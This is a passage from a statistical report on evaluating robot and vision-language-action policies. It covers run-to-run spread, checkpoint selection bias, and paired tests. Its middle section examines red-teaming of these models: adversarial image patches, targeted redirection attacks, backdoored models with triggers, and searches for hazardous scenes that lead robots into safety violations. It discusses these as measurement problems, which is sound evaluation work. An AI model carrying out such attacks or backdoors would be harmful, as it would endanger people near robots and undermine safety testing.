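Another run can widen the range but never narrow it. For normally distributed results, the average width is 1.69 true SDs for three runs, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten, according to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) finds that the width grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs, so it doesn't approach a fixed value as the SD does. Factories still use ranges to monitor production because workers can calculate them easily. They can allow for the growth because they know the size of each sample.

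The number of runs varies between robot papers, and more runs tend to produce a wider range, so thorough testing can make a policy look less consistent. A laboratory that runs a policy ten times will on average report a range 1.8 times as wide as one that runs it three times. To compare the two, readers can estimate the true SD by dividing the ten-run range by its factor of 3.08 and the three-run range by 1.69. In *WorldToken*, the average range over the 50 policies is 1.55 points, which gives an SD of 0.92 points, close to the 0.94 obtained by combining the 50 sample SDs directly (own calculations).

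Yang and colleagues also compare the two training seeds for each combination of model size and data. The median relative range is 1.74%, about half of the 3.40% for repeated tests of one checkpoint. A smaller range is expected here because it covers two results instead of three, and each is already an average of three evaluations, so it does not show that retraining a policy changes its score less than retesting it. If the training seed had no effect, the median would be only about 1.2% (own calculation), so the seed probably matters somewhat. In the most extreme case, the smallest model with the least data, the two seeds averaged 14.1% and 18.1%.

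Because the range depends on the number of runs, it also cannot serve as a 95% confidence interval. If results are spread symmetrically around the true mean, the range excludes that mean only when every result is on the same side of it. For n runs, the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 25% for three runs and 0.2% for ten. The range is therefore too narrow for a 95% interval with three runs and wider than necessary with ten.

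| Runs | Average width, in true SDs | Chance that the range contains the true mean | Chance that it contains the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 39 | 4.30 | over 99.9% | 95% |

### Where the next run will fall

The last column needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely, and that no two results are equal. Suppose researchers have made n runs and make one more. Each of the n + 1 results is equally likely to be the highest, so the new run has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of beating all the others. It has the same chance of being the lowest. The chance that it falls inside the old range is therefore:

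**1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)**

After three runs, the next one is as likely to fall outside the range as inside it. The chance that it falls inside reaches 95% only after 39 runs, and few robotics projects can do that many.

The *WorldToken* results allow a rough check of the formula, which gives a one in three chance that a third run falls between the first two. That would be about 17 of the 50 policies. The third run fell between the first two for 12 policies and tied with one of them for another 2 (own calculation), which is within normal chance variation.

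The worst run seen is also a poor guide to the worst that can happen. After three runs, the next has a 25% chance of being worse than all of them. If someone makes ten more runs, the chance that at least one is worse than the first three is 10/13, or 77%, because the lowest of the 13 is equally likely to be any of them. These probabilities don't show how much worse it will be. If the researchers had trained VLA-Adapter with only the two seeds that scored 42.5% and 45.5%, the range would have given no sign that a third seed could score zero.

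Exchangeability fails if conditions drift, for instance as a gripper wears out. It also fails if the next run is of a different kind, so the 50% chance does not apply when the range comes from retesting one checkpoint and the next score comes from a newly trained one.

The 50% is an average over all sets of three runs researchers might have obtained, so it can be far off for a particular set. One *WorldToken* policy succeeded in 573, 573 and 574 of its 1,150 episodes. If its results vary as much as those of the other policies, a fourth run has about a 6% chance of giving 573 or 574 (own calculation).

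The formula is not exact for success rates, because runs can tie when each rate comes from a whole number of successes. The chance is at least (n − 1)/(n + 1) if a result equal to one end of the range counts as inside, and at most that if it doesn't. The difference is small with 1,150 episodes per run but large with ten. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, a fourth ten-episode run has a 74% chance of landing within the range of the first three, ends included, but only a 19% chance of landing strictly between the ends (own calculation).

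With fewer than 39 runs, a 95% interval for the next run requires a stronger assumption. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval is:

**mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)**

The multiplier t is the same as in the confidence interval for a mean. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the next run, and the 1/n accounts for the uncertainty of the mean. More runs shrink only the 1/n, so the interval never shrinks to zero width.

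For three runs, the prediction interval extends 4.97 sample SDs on each side of the mean. The *WorldToken* policy that scored 61.04%, 56.96% and 60.00% has an observed range of about 4 points, but its prediction interval runs from 48.8% to 69.9%. For the policy with 573, 573 and 574 successes, the same formula gives 49.6% to 50.1%. Neither interval is much practical use, because an SD from three runs is so unreliable. The 50 sample SDs vary about as much as they would by chance if all the policies had the same true SD. Under that assumption, the combined SD gives a far more believable interval of ±2.2 points around each policy's mean (own calculations).

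### Publishing the best run

Publishing the highest run as the result tends to overstate a policy's mean performance. For a symmetric distribution, the expected maximum is above the mean by half the expected range, or about 1.5 SDs for ten normally distributed runs. If two policies are equally good and the SD is 1 point, a researcher who publishes the best of ten runs for one and a single run for the other will report an improvement of about 1.5 points on average.

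Three runs are enough to cause trouble. The best of the three *WorldToken* runs was on average 0.77 points above the policy's mean. Choosing the best run would also have changed the order of the four larger models trained on the most data with the first seed (own calculations):

| Model size | Mean of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 59.07% | 60.09% |
| 219 million parameters | 59.33% | 61.04% |
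| 649 million parameters | 58.81% | 60.52% |
| 1.49 billion parameters | 59.65% | 60.43% |

The policy with the lowest mean ranks second by best run, and the policy with the highest mean ranks third. The means are also too close to establish an order, but ranking by mean at least does not favour the policy with the luckiest run.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score has the same effect, and papers do this more openly. *STARE-VLA* (2025) tests some of its models every 1,000 steps over 50,000 training steps and reports the best checkpoint. For other models it tests 100 or 200 checkpoints, depending on the benchmark, which gives them more chances of a lucky score. Even with the paper's 300 episodes per test, the best of ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 80%, would score about 3.6 points too high on average (own calculation). For its ablations, which remove or change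 parts of the method, the paper reports the final checkpoint instead, which avoids this bias.

Luck explains only part of the gap between the best checkpoint and the later ones. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, compares the best of about 20 checkpoints with the mean of the last five. The best checkpoint scored between 5.5 and 13.6 points higher on average, depending on the training method. On one task, closing a dishwasher, a method called DEAS peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%, a decline that chance can't explain. The benchmark's main results use the mean of the last five because the researchers could fix that rule in advance.

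As a partial remedy, *WireCraft* chooses checkpoints by how often the robot reaches the connector and also reports how often it inserts the cable, which is a stricter test. But both rates come from the same episodes, so a checkpoint that was lucky in reaching probably had more chances to insert as well.

Retesting checkpoints on new episodes works better. The checkpoint Jia chose succeeded in 24 of 36 episodes on the scenes used to choose it, but in only 18 of 36 on new scenes. Its training data came from the first set of scenes, which may explain part of the drop. A neighbouring checkpoint reached 21 of 36 on the new scenes, but Jia declined to report that as the result because it would have meant choosing by the test score. The original model had scored 17, so the conclusion was that the chosen checkpoint did about as well as the original. *SOAR* also retested its final checkpoints on separate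 episodes, without any selection, and its method still had a higher mean than its competitor MP1 in all five groups of tasks.

The best of several attempts is a legitimate measure when the user gets several attempts in practice, as some attackers do. Its label should then include the number of attempts.

### Listing every run

When there are only a few runs, it is best to publish the result of every run. In *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015) reviewed 703 articles from leading physiology journals and found that most presented continuous data in bar or line graphs, even though very different data can produce identical graphs. They recommend plotting every data point when samples are small.

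For robot policies, a small plot with one dot per run is enough. Putting the runs in the order they were tested also lets readers look for drift, which the summary statistics can't show. If there is only space for a summary, the range needs the number of runs beside it and a note on what changed between runs.

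## Repeated runs in attack and safety tests

The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret than a task success rate because papers use the term for quite different events, and because one "run" may include a search for a scene in which the robot fails.

### What counts as a successful attack

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLA models, defines the first three versions in the table below. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourth to test whether VLA models behave dangerously when a scene contains a hazard.

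| Version | Event counted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ASR | The robot fails its task for any reason | It includes failures that would have happened anyway |
| Static ASR | The arm stays still for the whole episode | Some policies also freeze without an attack |
| Targeted ASR | The robot carries out the actions the attacker chose | The robot may be unable to do them even when asked |
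| Safety violation rate | The robot does something on a list of dangerous acts, such as grasping a knife | It depends on the list, and a weak policy may never get far enough to do harm |

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it carry out a chosen sequence of movements, so an untargeted attack with a 90% success rate isn't necessarily stronger than a targeted attack with a 50% success rate.

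A robot policy can complete its task and still commit a safety violation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the VLA model π0.5 did both in 63.6% of all attempts. These attempts would count as successes in a test that measured only task completion.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which cases are counted. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calculates its targeted ASR only over cases it classes as attackable. If an attack succeeds in 30 of 100 cases and only 60 are attackable, the ASR is 50% of attackable cases but 30% of all cases. The paper separately reports how often the model reaches the attacker's target when asked to directly. It also counts a failed search for an attack as an unsuccessful attack, which gives a lower ASR than leaving those cases out.

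Some papers give an attack partial credit when the robot still completes the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalized ASR alongside the untargeted one. A failed episode scores 1, and a completed episode scores between 0 and 1 depending on how much longer it took than the same episode without the attack. One attack had an untargeted ASR of 12.0% and a normalized ASR of 73.3% in the same test, so most of the second figure came from delays. The normalized ASR would usually be above zero even without an attack, because chance differences in episode length don't cancel. A repeat that happens to be slower gets a positive score, but a faster one gets zero instead of a negative score.

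### Ordinary failures in the untargeted rate

An untargeted attack success rate (ASR) is 1 minus the task success rate under attack, so it can exaggerate the effect of an attack on a policy that often fails without one. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the VLA model π0 succeeded in 6% of episodes without an attack and 0% with one on the hard version of a task with a burger and fries. The untargeted ASR would be 100%, although the attack lowered the success rate by only 6 percentage points. The paper reports the drop in success instead.

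Researchers need the failure rate without the attack, measured with the same checkpoint, tasks and time limit. A harmless change of the same kind is a useful second baseline. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured both. Their attack adds a small image patch to what the robot's cameras see, and their second baseline is a patch of random noise of the same size. These are their failure rates for π0, with the last two columns calculated for this report:

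| LIBERO suite | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch | Added by the attack, in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.5% | 4.0% | 29.8% | 26.3 | 27% |
| Object | 2.3% | 4.3% | 39.5% | 37.2 | 38% |
| Goal | 12.0% | 17.5% | 44.3% | 32.3 | 37% |
| Long | 40.8% | 51.9% | 70.7% | 29.9 | 51% |

The attack is most effective on LIBERO-Long when measured by the failure rate under attack, but LIBERO-Long ranks third when measured by the failures the attack adds. The last column divides the added failures by the successes without the attack, which puts LIBERO-Long first again. This measure assumes that the attack never makes an episode succeed that would otherwise have failed. All three measures are reasonable, but readers can calculate the second and third only if a paper gives the baseline.

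The random patch also raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO-Long, from 48.1% to 74.9%, so covering part of the image caused much of the increase in failures, whatever the pattern.

The baseline failure rate is also an estimate, and its uncertainty widens the interval for the difference between it and the attacked rate. For π0 on LIBERO-Long, each failure rate comes from 1,500 episodes over three seeds. If the episodes are independent, the 95% intervals are about ±2.5 points for the baseline, ±2.3 for the attacked rate and ±3.4 for the 29.9-point difference (own calculations).

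This hardly matters when the effect is large, but it can determine whether a weak attack appears to work at all. In *AttackVLA*, one untargeted attack had an average ASR of 24.75% against the VLA model π0-fast. Li and colleagues also trained three versions of π0-fast with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, these versions failed in 22.3% to 24.5% of episodes. They are only a rough baseline, because they are different checkpoints and the backdoor training may have made them slightly worse, but ordinary failures could explain nearly all of the 24.75%. Li and colleagues warn that an untargeted ASR mixes ordinary failures with those caused by the attack.

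A missing baseline can also hide a difference between test procedures. The 12.0% untargeted ASR that Wang and colleagues reported was for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long. Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails in 48.1% of LIBERO-Long episodes with no attack. An attack is unlikely to make a robot fail so much less often, so the two studies probably counted differently. Wang and colleagues may have left out episodes that fail without the attack, since their normalized ASR needs a completed episode to compare with. Reporting the failure rate without an attack beside the simulation results would have settled the question.

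Their test on a real robot does include a baseline, with 50 trials per task and condition. A printed patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The second task looks more vulnerable by untargeted ASR (92% versus 88%) but less vulnerable by the drop in success rate (50 points versus 60). The 95% intervals for both drops are about ±15 points (own calculation), so the order of the drops could easily be chance.

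### Six models and ten runs in *RedVLA*

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs more fully than the other attack papers discussed here. They built 135 starting scenes from LIBERO tasks, each with one added hazard, and sorted them into ten scenarios. In state-level scenarios, a single event, such as knocking over a wine bottle, counts as a violation. In cumulative-level scenarios, a violation requires repeated events, such as hitting a plate several times. In conditional-level scenarios, it requires events in a certain order, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it.

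They tested six VLA models in ten runs each. For each run, they calculated the ASR in each of the ten scenarios and averaged these rates with equal weight. They reported the mean, sample SD, 95% confidence interval and range of the ten run averages. The last column shows our own calculation of the interval, using the t multiplier for ten runs.

| Model | Mean ± SD | Published 95% interval | Range | 95% interval with t |
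|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.8 ± 5.7% | 61.3% to 68.4% | 56.5% to 76.1% | 60.7% to 68.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.6 ± 4.7% | 87.7% to 93.5% | 80.4% to 96.8% | 87.2% to 94.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 90.0 ± 5.4% | 86.6% to 93.3% | 79.3% to 98.5% | 86.1% to 93.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 90.4% to 93.0% | 88.9% to 95.0% | 90.2% to 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2 ± 4.5% | 90.4% to 96.0% | 81.8% to 96.8% | 90.0% to 96.4% |
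| π0.5 | 95.5 ± 2.6% | 93.8% to 97.1% | 90.8% to 98.8% | 93.6% to 97.4% |

The repeated runs support OpenVLA's low ASR, since its highest run was below every run of the other five models. Those five are much harder to rank because their ranges all include the values from 90.8% to 95.0%. With one run per model, their order could have been different. VLA-Adapter has the lowest mean of the five and π0.5 the highest, but if the results are normally distributed, VLA-Adapter would have the higher ASR in about 18% of single-run comparisons (own calculation).

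The published intervals use the multiplier 1.96 instead of 2.26, the t value for ten runs. For OpenVLA, the published half-width is 1.96 × 5.7 / √10 = 3.5 points, while the t value gives 4.1. The intervals are therefore about 13% too narrow. This error is small and changes none of the conclusions.

For some single scenarios, the formula gives intervals that include impossible values. One OpenVLA-OFT scenario has a mean of 93.3% and an SD of 21.2 points, which gives an upper end of 106.4%. The paper cuts this off at 100%.

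The formula fails in a scenario about the misuse of dangerous items, where all six models scored 100.0 ± 0.0% and the published interval is therefore 100% to 100%. Ten runs of the scenario's three scenes make 30 attempts per model, and the Wilson interval for 30 violations in 30 attempts is 88.6% to 100%. For a claim about other scenes of the same kind, the evidence is closer to three violations in three scenes, which gives 44% to 100% (own calculations).

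### Fourteen scenes with 40% of the weight

The scenarios differ greatly in size, which strongly affects the averages. The table shows OpenVLA's results, with scene counts taken from another table in the paper. The last column, calculated for this report, shows each scenario's share of the sum of the ten variances.

| Scenario | Scenes | Mean ± SD | 95% interval | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
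| State: dangerous item misuse | 32 | 91.5 ± 3.6% | 89.3% to 93.7% | 84% to 97% | 0.5% |
| State: resource damage | 35 | 96.7 ± 2.2% | 95.3% to 98.1% | 94% to 100% | 0.2% |
| State: robot damage | 32 | 96.7 ± 2.6% | 95.1% to 98.3% | 94% to 100% | 0.3% |
| Cumulative: dangerous item misuse | 3 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative: resource damage | 13 | 97.6 ± 3.9% | 95.2% to 100% | 92% to 100% | 0.6% |
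| Cumulative: robot damage | 6 | 61.8 ± 13.8% | 53.2% to 70.4% | 33% to 83% | 7.9% |
| Conditional: dangerous item misuse | 3 | 26.5 ± 21.1% | 13.4% to 39.6% | 0% to 67% | 18.6% |
| Conditional: environmental harm | 5 | 28.0 ± 16.9% | 17.5% to 38.5% | 0% to 60% | 11.9% |
| Conditional: resource damage | 3 | 23.1 ± 15.9% | 13.2% to 33.0% | 0% to 33% | 10.5% |
| Conditional: robot damage | 3 | 26.6 ± 34.4% | 5.2% to 48.0% | 0% to 100% | 49.4% |

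With three scenes, a run can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the range of 0% to 100% for conditional robot damage is a difference of only three scenes. Only one set of results fits the published statistics: five runs with no violations, three with one, one with two and one with three (own calculation).

The four conditional-level scenarios account for about 90% of the summed variances, and conditional robot damage alone accounts for half. For the other five models, the four scenarios account for between 81% and 93% (own calculations). Almost all of the visible variation between runs therefore comes from 14 scenes.

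This variation is about what chance would produce. If every attempt were an independent random draw with its scenario's average probability, OpenVLA's overall average would have an SD of about 5.3 points (own calculation), close to the observed 5.7. The averages vary this much because a few scenes have a large weight in them.

Equal weights also affect the main comparison between models. The 14 conditional-level scenes are 10% of all scenes but carry 40% of the weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenVLA-OFT completes more ordinary tasks than OpenVLA but has an ASR 25.6 points higher, and they suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe behaviour. The conditional-level scenes account for 25.1 points of this gap. If every scene had the same weight, the two models' ASRs would be 86.7% and 93.4%, a gap of less than 7 points (own calculations).

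Equal weights for scenarios suit questions about types of hazard, and equal weights for scenes suit questions about this particular collection. The large gap, however, depends on only a few scenes, all from long tasks. OpenVLA completes only about half of such tasks when no hazard is present, and Zhang and colleagues consider this the likely reason for its low ASR. A robot that can't turn on the stove can't burn a book on it, so a low violation rate can mean that the robot is not very capable.

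The main table gives π0.5 an average task success rate of 62.1%, but the table's ten rows average 66.9% (own calculation). The appendix with the repeated runs gives 67.0%, so the 62.1% is probably a mistake. The averages for four other models have similar errors.

### Repeating the search or testing its results again

In many attack and hazard tests, a program searches for a patch, an instruction or a scene that makes the robot fail. "Ten independent runs" can mean that the researchers repeated the search ten times, and the spread then shows how much the outcome of a search varies. Or they may have searched once and tested the result ten times, which shows how reliably it causes a failure.

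*RedVLA* lets the robot act in a starting scene, adjusts the scene if no violation occurs, and tries again. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues do not state outright whether each run repeated this search, but their results strongly suggest that it did. They also tested the scenes they had found again, with new trials:

| Model | ASR over ten runs | Violation in one new trial | Violation in at least one of five new trials |
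|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.8% | 45.9% | 63.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.6% | 70.5% | 85.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 90.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.7% | 69.5% | 80.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 59.3% | 87.7% |

The averages over the ten runs are 19 to 36 points higher than the third column, which makes sense if each run was a search with up to ten rounds. If the runs had been single tests of scenes already found, their averages should have been close to that column.

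However, each search began from the same 135 scenes, which annotators had built by hand and adjusted until another VLA model committed the violation. The runs did not repeat that step, so the SDs do not include any variation that would come from having a different team build the scenes.

The drop in new trials is to be expected when a search keeps a scene because the robot failed there once. Suppose 100 scenes each have a 10% chance of a violation per attempt, and the "search" repeats each scene without changing anything. Within ten attempts, about 65 of the scenes will produce a violation, so the search has an ASR of 65%. In one new trial of each of those 65 scenes, the robot would commit a violation in only six or seven, because these scenes are no more dangerous than the other 35 (own calculation).

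Most of the 95.5% for π0.5 appears to come from having up to ten chances. In one trial of the starting scenes, before any adjustment, π0.5 committed a violation 57.0% of the time. After the search, the rate was only slightly higher, at 59.3%. Scenes found with OpenVLA produced more violations in π0.5 (65.4%) than scenes found with π0.5 itself. For OpenVLA-OFT, the search did make the scenes more dangerous, raising the rate from 46.9% to 70.5%.

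The high ASR still estimates how often a tester with ten rounds will find a violation, which is useful to a safety team looking for weaknesses. Researchers need new trials to estimate how often the robot will cause harm in a scene like the one found, just as they do to evaluate a checkpoint chosen by its test score. They should also give the unadjusted scenes the same number of attempts to measure how much the search itself contributes.

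### Success in at least one of K trials

The last column of the table above is ASR@5. ASR@K is the share of scenes in which at least one of K independent trials produces the violation. It is suitable when an attacker can try repeatedly or a robot will meet the same situation many times.

If a scene has a violation probability p in each trial, all K trials avoid a violation with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The ASR@K for that scene is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The overall ASR@K is the mean of this over all scenes, which cannot be calculated from the average ASR alone. Consider two sets of scenes with an average ASR of 50% (own calculations):

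| Scenes | ASR | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every scene has a violation probability of 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half always produce a violation, half never do | 50% | 50% |

In the first set, almost any scene will cause harm eventually. In the second, half the scenes are completely safe, and someone could look for what they have in common. The two sets need different precautions, but a single average does not distinguish them.

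The new trials in *RedVLA* lie between these extremes. OpenVLA had an ASR of 45.9% in its own scenes. Its ASR@5 would have been 95.4% if all the scenes had been equally dangerous, and 45.9% if each scene had always or never produced a violation. The reported ASR@5 was 63.7%, so OpenVLA's scenes differed a lot in how dangerous they were. For π0, equally dangerous scenes would have given 98.7%, and the reported value was 89.3%, so its violations depended less on the scene and more on chance than OpenVLA's did (own calculations).

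To estimate ASR@K, researchers can run n trials in each scene, with n at least as large as K, and count the violations c. The estimate for the scene is:

**1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)**

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the n trials, and C(n − c, K) is the number of ways to choose K trials without a violation. The formula gives the share of all sets of K trials that contain at least one violation. It is unbiased because each set of K trials is a sample of K independent trials, and averaging over all sets does not change the expected value. Researchers who test code-writing language models use the same formula under the name pass@k.

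If a robot commits 2 violations in 10 trials and K is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five trials, and 56 of them contain no violation. The estimated chance of at least one violation in five trials is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Inserting the measured rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ gives 67.2%. This shortcut is too low on average because (1 − p)ᴷ is a curved function of p, so errors in the measured rate do not cancel.

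Researchers should estimate ASR@K for each scene and then average over scenes. Pooling all the trials first treats every scene as equally dangerous, which usually makes ASR@K too high. They should also state K whenever they report ASR@K, because the value can only rise as K grows. For example, an attack with an ASR@10 of 80% may be much weaker than one with an ordinary ASR of 70%.

### What other attack papers report

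Most of the other papers give no measure of spread for their success rates. Yang and colleagues tested two VLA models on easy and hard versions of 13 simulated tasks, with and without an attack. They averaged every result over ten runs with different seeds but published only the means. They do not state how many episodes each run had, but it must have been more than one, because the mean of ten single episodes would be a multiple of 10%, and the paper has values such as 83% and 38%. For one model on the easy tasks without the attack, the table gives an average success rate of 57.1%, but the 13 tasks average 59.5% (own calculation), and the paper does not explain the difference.

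*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests a fine-tuned OpenVLA against many kinds of changes to its images and instructions. It reports the failure rate, which it also treats as the attack success rate, and its main table has no unattacked baseline. Each task was run five times, which would give 50 episodes for a full LIBERO suite. However, most of the percentages for the changed instructions and noisy images fit totals of 42 episodes on Spatial and Goal, 30 on Object and 24 on Long (own calculation).

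With so few episodes, some of the attacks may have had no effect. One of the changed instructions led to a failure rate of 50% on LIBERO-Long. If that is 12 of 24 episodes, the Wilson interval is 31% to 69%, which includes the 48.1% failure rate that Xu and colleagues found for OpenVLA without an attack. For a failure rate of 75%, the interval is 55% to 88% (own calculations), which would suggest a real effect if the baseline were the same. But Yan and colleagues stopped each episode after 200 steps, while other LIBERO tests allow up to 520 for the long tasks. The shorter limit could easily cause more failures even without an attack, so a baseline from another paper is a poor replacement for one from their own tests.

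| Paper | Repetition and number of episodes | Spread of success rates | Unattacked baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten runs on 135 scenes per model; 10 trials per task on real robots | SD, 95% interval and range in simulation | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Three seeds, with 500 episodes per suite and seed | A ± without a clear definition | Yes, and a random patch |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten seeds per task, episodes per run not stated | None | Yes |
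| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 episodes per suite; 50 trials per task and condition on a real robot | None | Only on the real robot |
| Li and colleagues | 200 trials on a real robot | None | For the backdoored models |
| Yan and colleagues | Five trials per task | None | Not in the main table |

A large number of episodes partly makes up for missing repetitions. The study by Wang and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per suite, so readers can calculate an interval of about ±3 points or less for each rate from the counts. That interval doesn't include variation between searches, and a second search might have produced a stronger or weaker patch.

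Without an added hazard, π0 committed a safety violation in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 93.2% in the *RedVLA* searches. The 0.5% baseline is low partly because some violations, such as picking up a knife, are impossible when the hazard is absent. A more demanding baseline would place the knife at random in the scene and give the robot the same number of attempts as in the searches.

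## Comparing two policies or two attacks

Deciding which of two policies is better requires estimating the difference between their success rates, and that estimate has its own uncertainty. Checking whether the two policies' confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating that uncertainty.

### Overlapping intervals

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, added modules to the VLA model π0.5 that predict the scene a moment later. They ran the original checkpoint and several versions of their own model on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes. The original succeeded in 8,470 episodes (84.4%) and a simplified version of the new model in 8,588 (85.6%). The 95% intervals overlap, at 83.7% to 85.1% and 84.9% to 86.3%. Yet the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 2.2 points, even if the results are treated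 as two separate samples (own calculations), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

For two independent samples with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the interval is:

**difference ± 1.96 √(SE₁² + SE₂²)**

When both standard errors are 0.35 points, a difference of 0.97 points between the two rates is enough for the 95% confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero, but the two separate intervals overlap until the difference reaches 1.37 points (own calculations). Requiring the separate intervals not to overlap is stricter because it allows for one rate being too high by its full margin of error while the other is too low by its full margin, which rarely happens.

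Two policies clearly differ if their independent 95% intervals don't overlap, but overlapping intervals don't settle whether they differ. An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't show that the policies are equal, because every other value in the interval also fits the data.

### Two pancake policies

Some researchers prefer to ask directly how likely it is that one policy is better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this for their two pancake policies. With all success probabilities equally likely at the start, the posterior distributions are as follows (means and SDs are own calculations):

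| Policy | Successes | Posterior | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | Beta(16, 4) | 80.0% | 8.7 points |
| B | 11 of 17 | Beta(12, 7) | 63.2% | 10.8 points |

To compare the policies, a computer repeatedly draws one success probability from each distribution and counts how often B's is higher, which happens in 11% of the draws. A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer. The difference (A minus B) has a mean of 16.8 points and an SD of √(8.7² + 10.8²) = 13.9 points, so zero is 1.2 SDs below the mean, and a normal distribution has 11% of its probability below that point (own calculation).

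With fewer than half as many attempts, if A succeeded in 5 of 6 and B in 6 of 9, the chance that B is better would be 28% (own calculation).

The 11% is the Bayesian probability that B is better. It differs from a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the policies were equally good. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two separate counts, gives p = 0.26 here (own calculation). The Bayesian figure is easier to interpret, but it starts from the assumption that the two success probabilities are unrelated. Kress-Gazit and colleagues trained both policies on the same demonstrations, and someone who expects such policies to perform similarly would put the chance that B is better above 11%.

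### McNemar's test

Both calculations so far treat the two sets of episodes as separate samples. When both policies face the same scenes, researchers can compare them scene by scene, which usually gives a more precise answer. The standard method for success and failure is McNemar's test:

1. Run both policies on the same scenes and pair their results.
2. Set aside the scenes where both succeed or both fail, since these do not favour either policy.
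3. Count the scenes where only the first policy succeeds (b) and those where only the second does (c). These are the discordant pairs.
4. If the policies are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Calculate how often b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs.

The exact p-value is:

**p = 2 × (C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ**

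Here m is the smaller of b and c. The result is capped at 1.

Chen and colleagues tested a new model and a comparable version of π0.5 on 1,000 CALVIN sequences of five instructions each. In 11 sequences only the new model completed all five instructions, and in 1 only π0.5 did. If the two models were equally good, each of these 12 sequences would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, and 1 + 12 = 13 of them contain at most one head. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 26/4,096, or 0.6%. The new model is therefore probably better at finishing these sequences, although it finishes only about 1% of them.

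For larger counts, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* uses an approximation, comparing (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Values above 3.84 give p below 0.05.

A p-value does not show how large the difference is. For n paired scenes, an approximate 95% interval is:

**(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

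The discordant counts can also show where a gain comes from. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* compares two of its models with baselines on the same LIBERO-Plus tasks. When the camera had moved, one model succeeded alone in 71 tasks and its baseline alone in 9, a difference that chance would almost never produce. For the other model, the counts were 31 and 28, which gives p = 0.79 (own calculation). That model did better when the robot's starting position had changed, succeeding alone in 45 tasks while its baseline succeeded alone in 10.

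### One small gain in two studies

The study of geometric models compared GR00T-N1.5 with three versions of it that add 3D information. One version used Spatial Forcing, which trains the model's internal signals to resemble those of a 3D-reconstruction network. On LIBERO, ordinary GR00T averaged 87.9% and the Spatial Forcing version averaged 91.5%. The 3.6-point gap was not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.295).

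However, the 87.9% is probably a mistake. On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 short tasks, the paper lists 81.8% for ordinary GR00T and 90.0% for Spatial Forcing, with p = 1.000. A p-value of 1.000 is possible only if the two models' totals differ by at most one success. All three p-values for this suite are consistent with 80 successes in 90, or 88.9%, for ordinary GR00T. That score would raise its average to 89.7% and shrink the gap to 1.8 points (own calculations).

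The paper also states that each suite had 500 trials, but 500 trials cannot produce a rate such as 96.7%. The percentages fit 150 trials for each of three suites and 90 for LIBERO-90, or 540 in total. With these counts, Spatial Forcing succeeded in 10 more trials than the baseline. The published p-value fits only one split of the discordant pairs, with 42 in which only Spatial Forcing succeeded and 32 in which only the baseline did. The test statistic is (10 − 1)² / 74 = 1.09, which gives p = 0.295. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 5.0 points (own calculations).

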